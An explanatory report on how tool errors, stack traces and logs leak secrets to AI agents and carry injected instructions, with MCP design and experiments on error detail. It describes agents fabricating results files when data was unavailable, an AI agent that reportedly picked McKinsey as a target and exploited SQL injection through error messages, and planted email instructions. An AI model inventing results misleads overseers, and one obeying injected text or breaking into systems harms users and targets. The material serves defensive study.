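# Error Messages, Stack Traces and Logs as an Unintended Information Channel to AI Agents

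## How an error message reaches an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, reads their results and chooses the next step. The tools are ordinary software, such as a database query or a command on a computer, and they often fail. When a tool fails, it usually produces text about the failure. Programmers used to write that text for themselves and each other, but agents now read it too and act on it. The text can contain information that nobody meant the agent to have, such as the layout of a database, a password or an internal network address. It can also contain instructions from an attacker, which the agent may follow as though its user had written them.

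### The agent loop

The model itself runs nothing. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, sets out a division of labour in which the model only asks and other software does the work. One round goes like this:

1. The agent framework, meaning the software around the model, sends the model the user's request and a description of each available tool.
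2. The model replies with a tool call, which names a tool and supplies the inputs for it.
3. The framework checks whether its permissions allow the call, asks a person for approval if the settings require it, runs the tool and collects the text that comes back.
4. The framework adds this text, the tool result, to the model's context (everything the model can read at that moment) and sends the whole lot back. The model then either calls another tool or writes its final answer, which ends the loop.

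Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a session in which a user asks Claude to fix some failing tests. Claude runs the tests and receives a tool result reporting three failures, which it relies on to make the fix. It reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again and tells the user that they pass. If the framework blocks a call, the model also receives the rejection as a tool result and typically tries something else.

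The model's only information about a tool comes from the tool's description and the text it returns. The model has no access to the database behind a query tool, the network, or the tool's source code, except where a result describes them. A failure comes back in much the same form as a success. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the developer puts the error message in the field that would otherwise hold the answer, and can add a flag marking it as an error. Claude may then summarise the error for the user. If the call itself was wrong, for instance because it lacked a required input, Claude corrects it and retries two or three times before apologising.

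He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, a paper on defending agents against planted instructions, put the loop into symbols. Let $T_u$ be the user's task, $A$ the agent's actions and $O$ its observations, that is, the tool results. The context at step $t$ is

$$H_t = (T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1}),$$

and the model draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on this context, $A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t)$. The new observation $O_t$ then joins the history. So an error message that arrives at step 3 can still influence the action at step 30, unless the framework has shortened the history in between.

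Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, Anthropic introduced the protocol in 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits, four times the figure at the start of the year. A program that offers tools or data through MCP is called an MCP server. For example, a database server can offer tools for running queries and, separately, a copy of the database's schema (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Some servers run on the user's machine and others run remotely on a company's platform. The AI application connects to each server separately, passes along the model's tool calls and returns the results to the model. A server's developer decides what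 its errors contain, and is often not the person who built the agent. *VATS* (Patel and Pai, 2026), a study of hostile error messages, observes that MCP gives the text of errors the same trust as the text of successful results.

### What error text contains

An exception is a signal, usually with a message, that a program raises when it cannot continue normally. Python's *Errors and Exceptions* explains that the last line of a printed error gives the type of exception and some detail about the cause. The stack trace above it lists the functions, files and line numbers that were active when the exception occurred, often with the lines of source code. If a program catches one exception and raises another in response, Python prints both by default. A developer who adds a friendlier error message this way therefore still exposes the technical one unless they turn off this chaining.

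A log is a stored record of events in a system, including errors and the input that caused them. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets standards for monitoring software, shows a typical log line with the time, a request identifier, the page requested and the network address the request came from. Telemetry is the broader term for all the data a running system produces about itself: logs, metrics (numbers such as an error rate) and traces. A trace records the path of one request through several services, and is different from a stack trace. It can include the server's address and port, the full path and query of a web address, and the text a visitor's browser sends to identify itself.

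The visitor's software chooses the string in that last item, so a log mixes facts about a company's own machines with text that strangers wrote. Logs also contain exceptions. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for exceptions in logs* recommends recording the type, message and stack trace of each one, and warns that the message "may contain sensitive information".

### A failed query

Take a fictional bookseller, Larkfield Books, whose staff can ask an agent about orders. An employee wants to know which orders went out late last week. The model calls a reporting tool and guesses that the orders table has a column named `ship_date`. It has no such column, and the tool returns this:

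```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "/srv/larkfield/common/db.py", line 31, in run_query
    cursor.execute(sql)
UndefinedColumn: column "ship_date" does not exist
HINT:  Perhaps you meant to reference the column "orders.shipped_on".
```

[a standard line from Python: the first error led to the second]

Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "/srv/larkfield/reports/late_orders.py", line 88, in late_orders
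    rows = run_query(sql)
  File "/srv/larkfield/common/db.py", line 34, in run_query
    raise RuntimeError("query failed on " + DB_URL) from exc
RuntimeError: query failed on
  postgresql://report_bot:plum-kettle-41@db07.internal.larkfield.example:5432/sales
```

| Part of the text | What it reveals | Who or what produced it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `column "ship_date" does not exist` | What went wrong, and little else | The database |
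| `orders.shipped_on` | Schema: a real table and column | The database, as a hint |
| `/srv/larkfield/common/db.py` and the other path | File paths, with function names and line numbers | Python's stack trace |
| `db07.internal.larkfield.example:5432` | Host name and port of the database server | A Larkfield developer's own message |
| `report_bot:plum-kettle-41` | A credential: user name and password | The same message |

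The line that explains the failure only repeats the agent's wrong guess. The hint discloses part of the schema, but the agent needs it to repair the query. The file paths would help a coding agent working on Larkfield's software, but not one that answers questions about orders. No agent in this loop needs the password, because the tool handles the connection. A verbose error contains more internal detail than its reader needs, so whether a given message is verbose depends on the reader.

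The database in the example is PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source system. In practice, it sends each error as separate fields rather than a single block. PostgreSQL's *Error and Notice Message Fields* lists these fields, of which only the severity, an error code and a short message are always present. The optional fields include further detail, a hint, the position of the mistake in the query and, for a limited number of error types, the names of the schema, table and column. How the fields are presented depends on the receiving software, so Larkfield's tool could have passed on only the code and the short message.

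A developer put the password in the error message, probably to make debugging easier. It was not part of the database's own error format. MITRE's *CWE-209*, the entry for this weakness in a public catalogue of software flaws, separates errors that a program's own code constructs from errors that come from its environment, whose wording the programmer does not directly control. Larkfield has one error of each kind. The mistake is realistic, since MITRE's list of observed cases includes a program that revealed a password when an attacker triggered certain database errors.

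### Disclosure and injection

The Larkfield error is an example of disclosure, the release of sensitive information through an error, a log or other diagnostic text. Everything in the error is true, but it includes a password that the reader should not have. Injection is a different problem, in which false or hostile text reaches a reader who acts on it. For example, an outsider who found a way to write the error's hint line could have used it to recommend an action that the employee never asked for. PostgreSQL defines a hint as advice that is "potentially inappropriate", as opposed to hard fact, so the forged hint would appear where a reader expects a suggestion about what to do next. Removing the password would leave the forged hint in place, and a filter that caught the forgery could let the password through.

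In the general form of this attack, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that an agent will read, without communicating with the model directly, so that the agent serves someone other than its user. He et al. describe an assistant asked to summarise the user's unread emails from that day. One email contains an instruction to forward the user's passport number, and the assistant, which has to read the email to summarise it, may comply. In their notation, a tampered observation $O_t'$ produces a tampered context $H_{t+1}'$, from which the same model draws its next action, so the attack does not require a fault in the model or the framework.

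The weakness is that a language model reads its context as one sequence of tokens, the short pieces into which software splits text. The user's request, the developer's rules and the error message all arrive in that sequence. A programmer who queries a database can send the command and the values separately, so that the database never runs a value as a command, but a language model has no equivalent separate channel. Frameworks label the parts, and developers train models to respect the labels, but the labels are also input to the model and do not enforce a separation. In Anthropic's format, a tool result travels in a message with the role "user", though inside a block that marks it as a tool result. He et al. write that models "often struggle to distinguish legitimate instructions from untrusted data".

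They also distinguish attacks by the tools the attacker needs. Some attacks require a tool that the user's task doesn't, such as a payment tool when the task is to summarize a document, and a framework can withhold that tool. Others only change the inputs to a tool the task does need, so withholding tools doesn't stop them.

I think errors are a harder case than emails, because an agent can summarise an email without following any instructions in it, whereas an agent repairing a fault is supposed to use the error to decide what to do.

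He and colleagues do not design their defence to stop attacks in which the user has handed a decision over entirely to content that an outsider can edit, for example by telling the agent to complete whatever to-do list it finds in a file. The request "Fix this error" comes close to handing over a decision in this way. The user wants the agent to follow the error text only on the subject of the bug, but rarely states that limit. Patel and Pai also suspect that models defer to error messages more than to other tool results.

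### Who reads the error

The Larkfield agent uses the hint as intended, to correct the column name and answer the employee, and the password does no harm as long as it spreads no further. Injection is the greater danger for an agent like this, because an attacker who can steer it can use its permissions and exploit its user's trust.

People may also read the error later, in the agent's output or its transcript. Claude incorporates errors into its replies, and Anthropic's agent software emits every tool result as a message that the surrounding application can display or store. The password could therefore appear in an employee's chat window or in a saved session that much of the company can open. The UK Home Office's *Securing application logging* describes the same risk in ordinary software, where some components log whole requests and responses, exposing login tokens and secrets to people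 who may use the log platform but have no right to that data. MITRE advises never saving passwords to log files and considering what would follow if attackers could view the logs. Another agent may also search the logs for the cause of a fault, and hostile text in a log can reach it long after the original event.

An attacker's agent can provoke errors in someone else's system on purpose. Every accurate detail in those errors helps it, including the hints that help an honest agent. MITRE notes that attackers can use such detail to "refine or optimize their original attack", and that even a difference in wording between two errors can show whether a user account exists. According to OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on web security, error messages in a system built from many small services can show which service handles which request. The loop an honest agent uses to correct a failed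 query works just as well for probing a stranger's database, which people did by hand long before language models could call tools.

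## How attackers have used verbose web errors

An attacker can send a website requests that its developers never expected, such as a date in the wrong format or a form with a field missing, and read the errors that come back. CWE-209, MITRE's catalogue entry for this flaw, applies when a product generates an error message containing "sensitive information about its environment, users, or associated data". MITRE rates the likelihood that attackers will exploit it as high. The information may be valuable in itself, as a password is, or it may help with a more serious attack.

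### What CWE-209 covers

In one of MITRE's examples, an attacker uses path traversal to get a program to open a file outside the folder it is supposed to serve. The attacker requests a file using a path that goes up through the parent folders, but has to know how many levels to go up. A failed attempt may return an error containing the full path of the installed program, which lets the attacker count the folders.

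MITRE also gives a short program that looks up a user's configuration file. The program checks that the user name contains only permitted characters, but if the file does not exist, it prints the full path it tried. Anyone who types a made-up name learns where the server keeps its configuration. MITRE's list of real flaws includes a worse case, in which an application ran with high privileges and let users name a file for it to process. When a user named a restricted file, the application failed to parse it and included the file's contents in the error.

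MITRE calls the configuration program's error message self-generated because the program's developer wrote it, and the developer can shorten it. Other messages are externally generated, such as one from the language interpreter after an exception that the program did not catch. For these, the developer can catch the exception, set up a default error page or configure the environment to display less. PHP, a language common on web servers, has a setting that turns off the display of errors.

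MITRE recommends that error messages contain only details useful to their intended audience, with enough information to avoid confusing users but not so much that it helps attackers. Messages should not reveal how the program detected the error, and the released product should not include debugging information.

Checking a program against these rules is difficult. MITRE considers manual review highly effective at finding the flaw, but warns that a program may have too many possible error conditions for reviewers to cover in the time available. Automated tools can detect stack traces and file paths, but generally not messages that break a business rule or a privacy requirement.

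### How database errors reveal table and column names

Suppose that Larkfield Books, the fictional shop with the failing report tool, also has a public website with a search box that sends commands to a database in a language called SQL. If the website's code builds each command by joining its own text to whatever the visitor typed, a visitor can type something that the database treats as part of the command, which is called SQL injection. To get much out of it, the attacker needs to know the command's structure and the names of the tables and columns, which a normal page of search results doesn't show.

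Errors can reveal this information in stages. An attacker's early attempt often breaks the command's syntax, and the database returns an error message that may quote the text near the fault. If the website displays that message, the attacker learns that the database treats typed text as code, and may see part of the developer's command. MITRE notes that such a message can expose the query's logic and possibly even passwords used in it.

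An attacker can next find column names by guessing, because a database returns one error for a column that does not exist and another for invalid syntax. The hint in the Larkfield error even included the correct column name. An attacker who knows the names can write commands that the database accepts.

The errors may then also reveal stored data. Databases often quote a value they could not process, so an attacker who makes the database fail on a stored value can read that value in the error message. Security testers call this error-based SQL injection.

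A site that hides its errors may still be open to blind SQL injection, in which the attacker infers data from the database through small differences in how the site responds. This usually takes many more requests, so hiding errors slows the attacker down. The flaw remains until the developer sends the visitor's text to the database separately from the SQL command.

### The ASP.NET padding oracle

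Slight differences between errors can reveal whether a user account exists. In September 2010, a much more damaging way to exploit differences between errors became public. It affected ASP.NET, Microsoft's software for building websites. Duong and Rizzo's *Cryptography in the Web* cites an estimate that a quarter of all websites used ASP.NET.

ASP.NET sites used a secret key to encrypt some of their data, then sent the encrypted data to the visitor's browser, which returned it with a later request. One example was the view state, a record of the forms on a page.

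The encryption worked on blocks of a fixed size, such as 16 bytes, and filled any space left in the last block with padding in a set pattern. When the data came back, the server decrypted it and checked the padding. In 2002, the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay showed that an outsider who can learn the result of this check can decrypt the data without the key (Rizzo and Duong, *Practical Padding Oracle Attacks*, 2010). In cryptography, an oracle is a system that provides hints in response to questions (Microsoft, *Understanding the ASP.NET Vulnerability*, 2010), and a padding oracle reveals whether the padding was valid.

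ASP.NET revealed whether padding was valid through its error codes. It returned one code when the padding was invalid and another when the padding was valid but the request failed for a different reason. An attacker could slightly change a piece of encrypted data, send it to the server, and learn from the code whether the decrypted text had valid padding. In the type of encryption ASP.NET used, changing one block alters the decrypted version of the next block in a predictable way, so when a change produced valid padding, the attacker could calculate the original byte.

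A byte has 256 possible values, so finding the right change takes about 128 attempts on average. For a block of $b$ bytes, the expected number of requests is

$$128 \times b,$$

or 2,048 for a block of 16 bytes. Each reply gives the attacker at most one bit of information, but a program can easily send thousands of requests.

Microsoft (2010) warned in the bulletin released with the fix that an attacker could read and tamper with the encrypted data and, on newer versions, retrieve any file within the web application. The configuration file was the most useful one to steal. Duong and Rizzo report that it held the site's secret keys in readable form by default, and that developers often kept database passwords there too.

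ASP.NET also used the same keys for trivial data, such as script references, and for the tickets that show a visitor has logged in. An attacker with the keys could forge a ticket and sign in as anyone, including an administrator. The vulnerable systems included Microsoft's website and DotNetNuke, a publishing system with more than 600,000 installations.

Microsoft (2010) published its first advisory on 17 September, 11 days before the fix. In the meantime, it told site owners to return the same error page for every error. Its security team called this "silencing the oracle", because an attacker who receives identical replies cannot tell valid padding from invalid.

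Even when the error pages are identical, the server may take longer to return them for one kind of failure than for another. The workaround for newer versions therefore added a random delay to the error page. Microsoft claimed only that these steps made the attack harder.

Identical error pages solved only part of the problem. They did not stop a second attack that Duong and Rizzo had found, which used an ASP.NET component that sometimes sent decrypted text back to the visitor. This attack was also faster, needing fewer than 2,000 requests on average to steal the configuration file, compared with about 18,400 for the one that relied on error codes. Site owners were unlikely to notice either attack, because the requests left no suspicious errors in the logs.

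The fix stopped both routes by signing all the data that ASP.NET encrypted, so that the server could detect and reject altered data. Microsoft's bulletin attributes the vulnerability to "improper error handling", whereas Duong and Rizzo regard the lack of authentication, which the signature supplied, as the most serious flaw. The second route supports their view. The error codes leaked the information in the first attack, but the server should not have processed altered data at all.

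### OWASP's category for mishandled errors

OWASP's periodic list, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), adds a category for Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions (A10). It covers improper error handling, logical errors and "failing open", in which a program grants access because a security check has broken down. *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025), by the developer-training company Secure Code Warrior, summarises OWASP's explanation that these problems arise when a program fails to prevent an unusual situation, fails to notice it, or responds to it badly or not at all.

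OWASP describes the category as new, but its 2004 and 2007 lists also had categories with error handling in their titles. According to MITRE's records, CWE-209 then moved between broader categories, including security misconfiguration in 2010 and insecure design in 2021.

Contributors gave OWASP data on more than 2.8 million applications for its 2025 Top 10 list. *Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions*, an unofficial guide at owasp-top-10.pages.dev, reports 769,581 occurrences in the A10 category and an average exploit score of 7.11, which it describes as among the highest. OWASP derives such scores from public records of known vulnerabilities.

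The number of occurrences in the category is a poor guide to how common verbose errors are. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists 24 weaknesses, and only four directly concern what an error page or debugging output reveals. The others include dividing by zero and failing to check a function's return value. For its ranking, OWASP also counts only how many applications have a weakness at least once, regardless of how often it occurs in each.

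*The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2026), a blog summary with the same title as OWASP's list, gives advice similar to MITRE's. It recommends that developers validate input early, catch errors and keep technical messages away from users, and that programs deny access by default if something breaks.

### The generic message and the log

Developers usually follow this advice by splitting an error in two. The user receives a short, general message with a reference number, and the log receives the details under the same number. Larkfield's failed report might produce this:

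```
Shown to the user:
  Sorry, we couldn't run this report. Reference: LF-20418

Written to the log:
  LF-20418  late_orders
  UndefinedColumn: column "ship_date" does not exist
  [stack trace, without the database password]
```

An employee who needs help gives the error's reference number to a developer, who looks it up. An outsider who triggers the same error learns very little from it, as long as the error code and response time do not vary with the cause.

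The arrangement depends on only trusted people being able to read the log, and several of MITRE's examples show how that can fail. In one, a banking program joins a user name and an account number into a database query and, if the query fails, writes the whole query to the log. The customer sees none of it, but anyone who can open the log learns the names of the table and its columns, which would make SQL injection easier. MITRE also lists a real program that saved administrators' credentials in a log that every user of the machine could read, and another that left the password for a private key in a software build log.

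This arrangement also assumes that whoever reads the log will treat it as a record of events and not as instructions, which may not hold when the reader is an AI agent. Giving the user only a reference number also suits people better than agents. A person can phone the help desk with the number, but an agent that guessed the wrong column name can't use it to correct its query. Tools built for agents therefore have a reason to return more detail, and some MCP servers have disclosed passwords and internal addresses in their errors.

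### CodeWall's agent and McKinsey's chatbot

On 9 March 2026 CodeWall, a London startup that sells automated security testing, reported that its AI agent had broken into Lilli. Lilli is the internal chatbot that staff at the consulting firm McKinsey use to search the firm's research and analyse documents. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes the following sequence:

1. The agent began with a domain name and no password. It found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which Lilli's software accepts requests, and 22 of them did not require a login.
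2. One of the 22 saved users' searches to a database. A request to it consisted of named fields, each with a value. Lilli's code handled the values safely but joined the field names directly into the SQL command.
3. The agent noticed that database errors repeated its field names word for word, and recognised this as a sign of SQL injection.
4. It made 15 further attempts. Each error revealed a little more about the structure of the query, until the database returned live data.

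The mistake in the second step is easy to make. In *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, D'Angelo, a co-founder of the AI-testing company Promptfoo, cites OWASP guidance that the usual protection for values does not cover table and column names. D'Angelo considers the incident a conventional software failure because nobody had to trick the model behind Lilli.

CodeWall says the agent could read and change the entire production database within two hours. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack, a technology news site, that the attack used $20 of tokens. The database also held Lilli's system prompts, the instructions that govern its replies. CodeWall does not report changing these prompts, but an attacker could have done so to alter the advice that consultants received.

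According to D'Angelo, McKinsey told The Register, another technology news site, on the day of CodeWall's post that it had fixed the issues within hours. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), which the firm published on its website two days later, confirms that a security researcher had alerted it to a vulnerability in Lilli. The statement does not describe the vulnerability or mention error messages, so those details rest on CodeWall's account. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended CodeWall's post before the two sides agreed on a publication date. If Price is right, McKinsey had a chance to correct the technical account.

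The two companies disagree mainly about what the agent reached. The Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* adds a comment from an unnamed person close to McKinsey.

| Subject | CodeWall's account | McKinsey's side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repair | McKinsey closed the open endpoints on 2 March, a day after CodeWall's email | McKinsey fixed the issue "within hours" |
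| Conversations | 46.5 million chat messages were accessible, including discussions of client work | An investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher, or any other unauthorised party, accessed client data or confidential client information |
| Documents | 728,000 files, with sensitive names and direct download links | The files sat in separate storage and were "never at risk", according to the person who spoke to the Financial Times |

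CodeWall's and McKinsey's accounts could both be accurate. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), an independent commentary, notes that CodeWall mostly describes what could be accessed, while McKinsey's statement is about what anyone actually accessed. CodeWall published no screenshots or other evidence of how many records the agent retrieved, so its figures could be counts of rows in the database. According to the commentary, the method is nevertheless technically sound and CodeWall probably did find a serious vulnerability.

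The same commentary questions the two-hour timeline because blind SQL injection is typically slow. CodeWall calls the agent's 15 attempts "blind" but also says that each one produced an informative error. The commentary suggests that the agent may have used errors to get in and then a slower method to extract data, but CodeWall has not published enough detail to settle this. The commentary also disputes CodeWall's claim that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail", since that depends on what the database owner chooses to record.

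It is also unclear how independently the agent acted. CodeWall writes that no human was in the loop and that the agent itself suggested McKinsey as a target. In a fuller account to The Stack, Price described asking a model for high-profile organisations that publish guidelines for reporting security flaws. In Price's view, following McKinsey's guidelines counted as explicit authorisation. According to the commentary, neither CodeWall nor the press has confirmed that those guidelines covered Lilli's live system.

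CodeWall has a commercial interest in the story. Its post ends with an appeal for customers, and Price told the Financial Times that the company had no other employees. By October it had raised $4 million, and SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents* cites the McKinsey attack as a demonstration of the product. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* has "reportedly" in its title and lists CodeWall's post as its only report.

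Generic error messages would have left the vulnerability in place, since the 22 endpoints would still have been open and Lilli would still have joined field names into its SQL. By CodeWall's account, though, the agent would have lost the clue that led it to the flaw and learned much less from the 15 attempts that followed. CodeWall also says that ZAP, a widely used open-source scanner, had missed the flaw, but one scanner run by a company that sells an alternative is weak evidence that agents find what scanners cannot. The reported method needed no unusual ability. The agent read an error meant for developers, inferred something about code it could not see and chose its next request accordingly.

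On 13 April, CodeWall reported a case at Bain, another consulting firm. According to its *Research & News* page, the agent first found login credentials in a public file on the web. CodeWall's *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform* describes an endpoint that accepted SQL commands directly and returned the results inside error messages. At McKinsey, by contrast, the errors had helped the agent work out the query. Generic error messages at Bain would have stopped the agent from reading the results this way, but the endpoint would still have accepted its commands.

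## Why tool builders give agents detailed errors

MCP's maintainers want failed tool calls to return text that a model can use to correct its next attempt. In November 2025 they changed the rules so that models would receive more of this text.

### How MCP reports a failed call

*Tools* (2026), the part of the current Model Context Protocol specification that covers tool calls, separates protocol errors from tool execution errors. This version of the specification dates from 28 July 2026.

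A protocol error usually means that the request itself is faulty, for example because it names a tool that does not exist or has the wrong structure. The server replies with a numeric error code and a short message in JSON-RPC, the message format that MCP uses.

A tool execution error means the server recognized the request but the tool could not carry it out, for example because an outside service failed or an input broke a business rule. The server then returns an ordinary tool result with the `isError` field set to true and text describing the problem. The specification gives an example from a flight-booking tool: "Invalid departure date: must be in the future. Current date is 08/08/2025."

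An error's category affects whether the model receives it. Under the specification, the application that connects the agent to the server should pass tool execution errors to the model "to enable self-correction". It may also pass on protocol errors, though the model is less likely to recover from these. Some applications do not pass them on. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide to the official TypeScript software development kit, describes a protocol error as a response "the model never sees".

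The specification also requires servers to "sanitize tool outputs" and advises applications to validate results before the model reads them. It includes a worked example of a helpful error but does not explain what a server should remove from an error to make it safe.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Until November 2025 the specification classed "invalid arguments" as protocol errors and "invalid input data" as tool execution errors, so a date in the past could count as either. In August 2025 the GitHub user fredericbarthelet proposed treating all such failures as tool execution errors in *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (2025).

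The proposal's main example is a flight-booking tool that accepts only future dates. A tool's formal description can specify that a date must have the form dd/mm/yyyy, but not that it must be later than today. A model can therefore follow the description and still fail. If the server answers with a protocol error, the model never receives the reason. According to fredericbarthelet, when a user gave only a day and month, the coding application Cursor typically filled in 2024 as the year, then repeated the same request three times. An error containing the current date would let the model correct the year at once.

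Model Context Protocol (2025) adopted the change in its November revision and gave the same reason, that it helps models correct themselves. The proposal predicts that models will complete significantly more tasks, but it includes no measurements.

The July 2026 revision kept the rule. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists new ranges for error codes and a required field for the type of result, but no change to how servers should report invalid inputs. The revision also gave models another reason to read errors. It removed sessions, so a server that must keep data between calls, such as a shopping basket, now gives the model an identifier to send back each time. If the identifier has expired, the specification advises the server to report this in a tool execution error so that the model can create a new basket.

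MCP still has no standard place for most of what an agent needs to know after a failure. Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, collected 21 failures from ten public MCP servers by sending harmless bad requests, such as calls to tools that did not exist. Mehan then checked what ordinary software could learn from each reply without interpreting the prose:

| What the reply showed | Standard fields only | With the text interpreted |
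| --- | --- | --- |
| The call failed | 18 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| The specific cause | 0 | 19 |
| What to repair, such as a particular input | 0 | 18 |
| Whether and when it is safe to retry | 0 | 0 |

The sample is small, Mehan coded it alone, and it leaves out timeouts and rate limits, where advice on retrying matters most. But these limitations don't affect the gap in the standard fields, which comes from the specification. A developer who wants to tell an agent why a call failed has to put the reason in the text.

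### The case for detail

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents — with agents* advises tool builders to write errors that communicate "specific and actionable improvements, rather than opaque error codes or tracebacks". A helpful error might include an example of a correctly formatted input.

Anthropic also recommends limiting what tools send the agent. It advises against returning stack traces as well as bare error codes, partly because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. It also recommends leaving out low-level technical identifiers that do not help the agent decide what to do.

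The best argument for detailed errors is that the tool often has information the model cannot work out, such as the time on the server's clock, the list of valid product codes or the state of a login. Without that information, a second attempt is another guess, and each guess takes time and costs money. If the tool sends a payment or writes a record, a careless retry may also repeat the payment or duplicate the record.

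An agent that does not understand a failure may also hide it by inventing results, which is worse than wasting a retry. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave a coding agent tasks that required data from a service that refused access. With the original errors, the agent still wrote a results file in two of six runs with one model and three of six with another. Since it could not get the data, it must have made up the contents. When the researchers' software added a note that retrying would not help and that the agent should tell the user, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Six tasks are too few to give a reliable rate.

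More generally, agents that recover from errors complete their tasks more often. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of 727 agent runs that contained errors, agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. Easier tasks may partly explain the gap, since they make both recovery and completion more likely.

### What the experiments found

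In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) kept the task the same and varied the detail in the feedback. They gave two small open models 50 text adventure games. In each game the model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and a separate program ran it. If a command was impossible, such as opening a chest that was already open, the program rejected the plan. The model had four attempts in all.

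| Feedback after a rejected plan | Games solved by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games solved by Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A short message that a numbered command was not allowed | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| The position of the bad command and the command itself, in labelled fields | 18 | 9 |
| The same facts plus up to 12 commands that were allowed, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same facts and allowed commands, in labelled fields | 36 | 29 |

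Almost all the improvement came from the list of allowed commands. The format and a more precise description of the mistake had little effect. More attempts did not make up for missing information. On a subset of 15 games, the two models given the short message solved four and two games respectively, whether they had four attempts or eight.

These results support the warning about blind retries, but the games are a favourable setting for detailed feedback, because few real tools can list every valid next step. Both models are also far weaker than the best ones in use at the end of 2026.

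In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested newer models and found a more complicated pattern. They took tasks from a standard benchmark for tool use, made one call in each task fail, and continued from that point with different error texts. They ran each of 168 scenarios three times with every combination of six texts and five OpenAI models, for 15,120 trials. They counted an agent as recovered if every service ended in the state it would have reached had the call worked.

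| Failure | "Operation failed." | Cause only | Cause and a correct next step (better of two wordings) | Cause and a step the agent could not take |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong unit or format | 83% | 79% | 82% | 81% |
| Missing required field | 86% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Expired login | 61% | 82% | 84% | 45% |
| Missing permission | 0% | 0% | 53% | 0% |
| Rate limit reached | 59% | 5% | 88% | 8% |

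Detail in the error message hardly mattered for malformed calls, because the agent could see its own call and usually found the mistake without help. The agent could not see an expired login or a missing permission, so the error message made a large difference in those cases.

More detail sometimes reduced recovery. Most agents stopped when the error message gave only a rate limit as the cause, but agents often tried again after "Operation failed." The experiment favored retrying because the repeated call succeeded immediately, whereas a real service might have refused it. Adding "Wait before retrying." to the rate-limit message left recovery at 6%, because the agents had no clock and the message didn't specify which call to repeat. Specifying the call raised recovery to 88%.

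For the expired login, one version of the error suggested a terminal command that the agent could not run. GPT-6 Astra, the largest model in the test, recovered in 75% of trials when the error gave only the cause and in 6% when it also suggested the command. When it saw the suggestion, it usually handed the problem back to the user, even though it had a login tool. Xu and Wu attribute this to newer models giving more weight to written instructions, which fits OpenAI's description of the model.

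The problem is common in real servers. Xu and Wu used OpenAI's Codex agents to label 3,001 error messages from 150 popular MCP servers. Nearly all gave a cause, and 949 also included a suggestion for what to do next. Of the 67 suggestions in errors about credentials, 62 were to run a terminal command, change a configuration or visit a web page. A developer could do these things, but an agent limited to the server's tools could not.

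The two experiments had different results on bad inputs, probably because of what the agent could see. In Xu and Wu's tasks, the user's request and the tool descriptions usually contained the correct value. In the games, the model often did not know which commands were possible. Larkfield's agent was more like the model in the games, because it could not have known that the shipping column was called `shipped_on`.

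*What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (Prokopiou, Aidinis and colleagues, 2026) found that model-written hints helped agents little more than raw database errors did. The agents wrote 2,471 queries in Cypher, a language for databases that store networks of connected items. When a query failed, some agents received hints based on a check of the query against the database's schema, and others received the raw error. Results exactly matched the reference answer for 20.9% of queries with the hints and 19.9% with the raw errors. The paper concludes that detecting the failure and trying again matters more than polished feedback. However, the raw errors were already detailed and the agents also had the schema, so the comparison does not support hiding the cause of a failure.

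An error message's effect also depends on whether the model sees it and where it appears. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026), removing earlier tool errors from the context of two small search agents raised their error rates from 18.6% to 22.6% and from 20.4% to 24.6%. But *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small language models became more likely to repeat a failed call after seeing it and its error. Most of that effect came from having the call in the transcript, not from the error message.

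Woo and colleagues kept the error text the same and changed its position. When a temporary error stayed in the tool result, five of six open models retried the call in at most 37% of cases, although retrying was correct. Moving the error into a note in the user's message made the same five models act correctly almost every time. Woo and colleagues warn that this gives text from a tool the greater authority of a user's message, which someone could exploit by putting instructions in an error.

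### The conflict with the web rule

Generic messages on public websites follow MITRE's principle that readers should get only the details they need. Anthropic's advice fits that principle, because an agent needs details to repair its call. But a server often cannot distinguish an honest agent from an attacker's. The allowed commands that helped the models in Ray and Goyal's games would also help someone explore a system they had no right to use.

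Xu and Wu's results suggest that the conflict is smaller for errors caused by malformed inputs. Attackers often probe a system with such inputs, as CodeWall's agent reportedly did at McKinsey, but the recent models performed almost as well when the error message was only "Operation failed." A server that documents its inputs well could therefore return little detail about malformed calls and still serve capable agents.

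Larkfield could also list the permitted columns in the reporting tool's description, so that the agent would not have to learn them from an error. MCP lets a server offer different tools to callers with different permissions. The shop could therefore hide this description from strangers, whereas an error that includes column names reveals them to anyone who guesses wrong.

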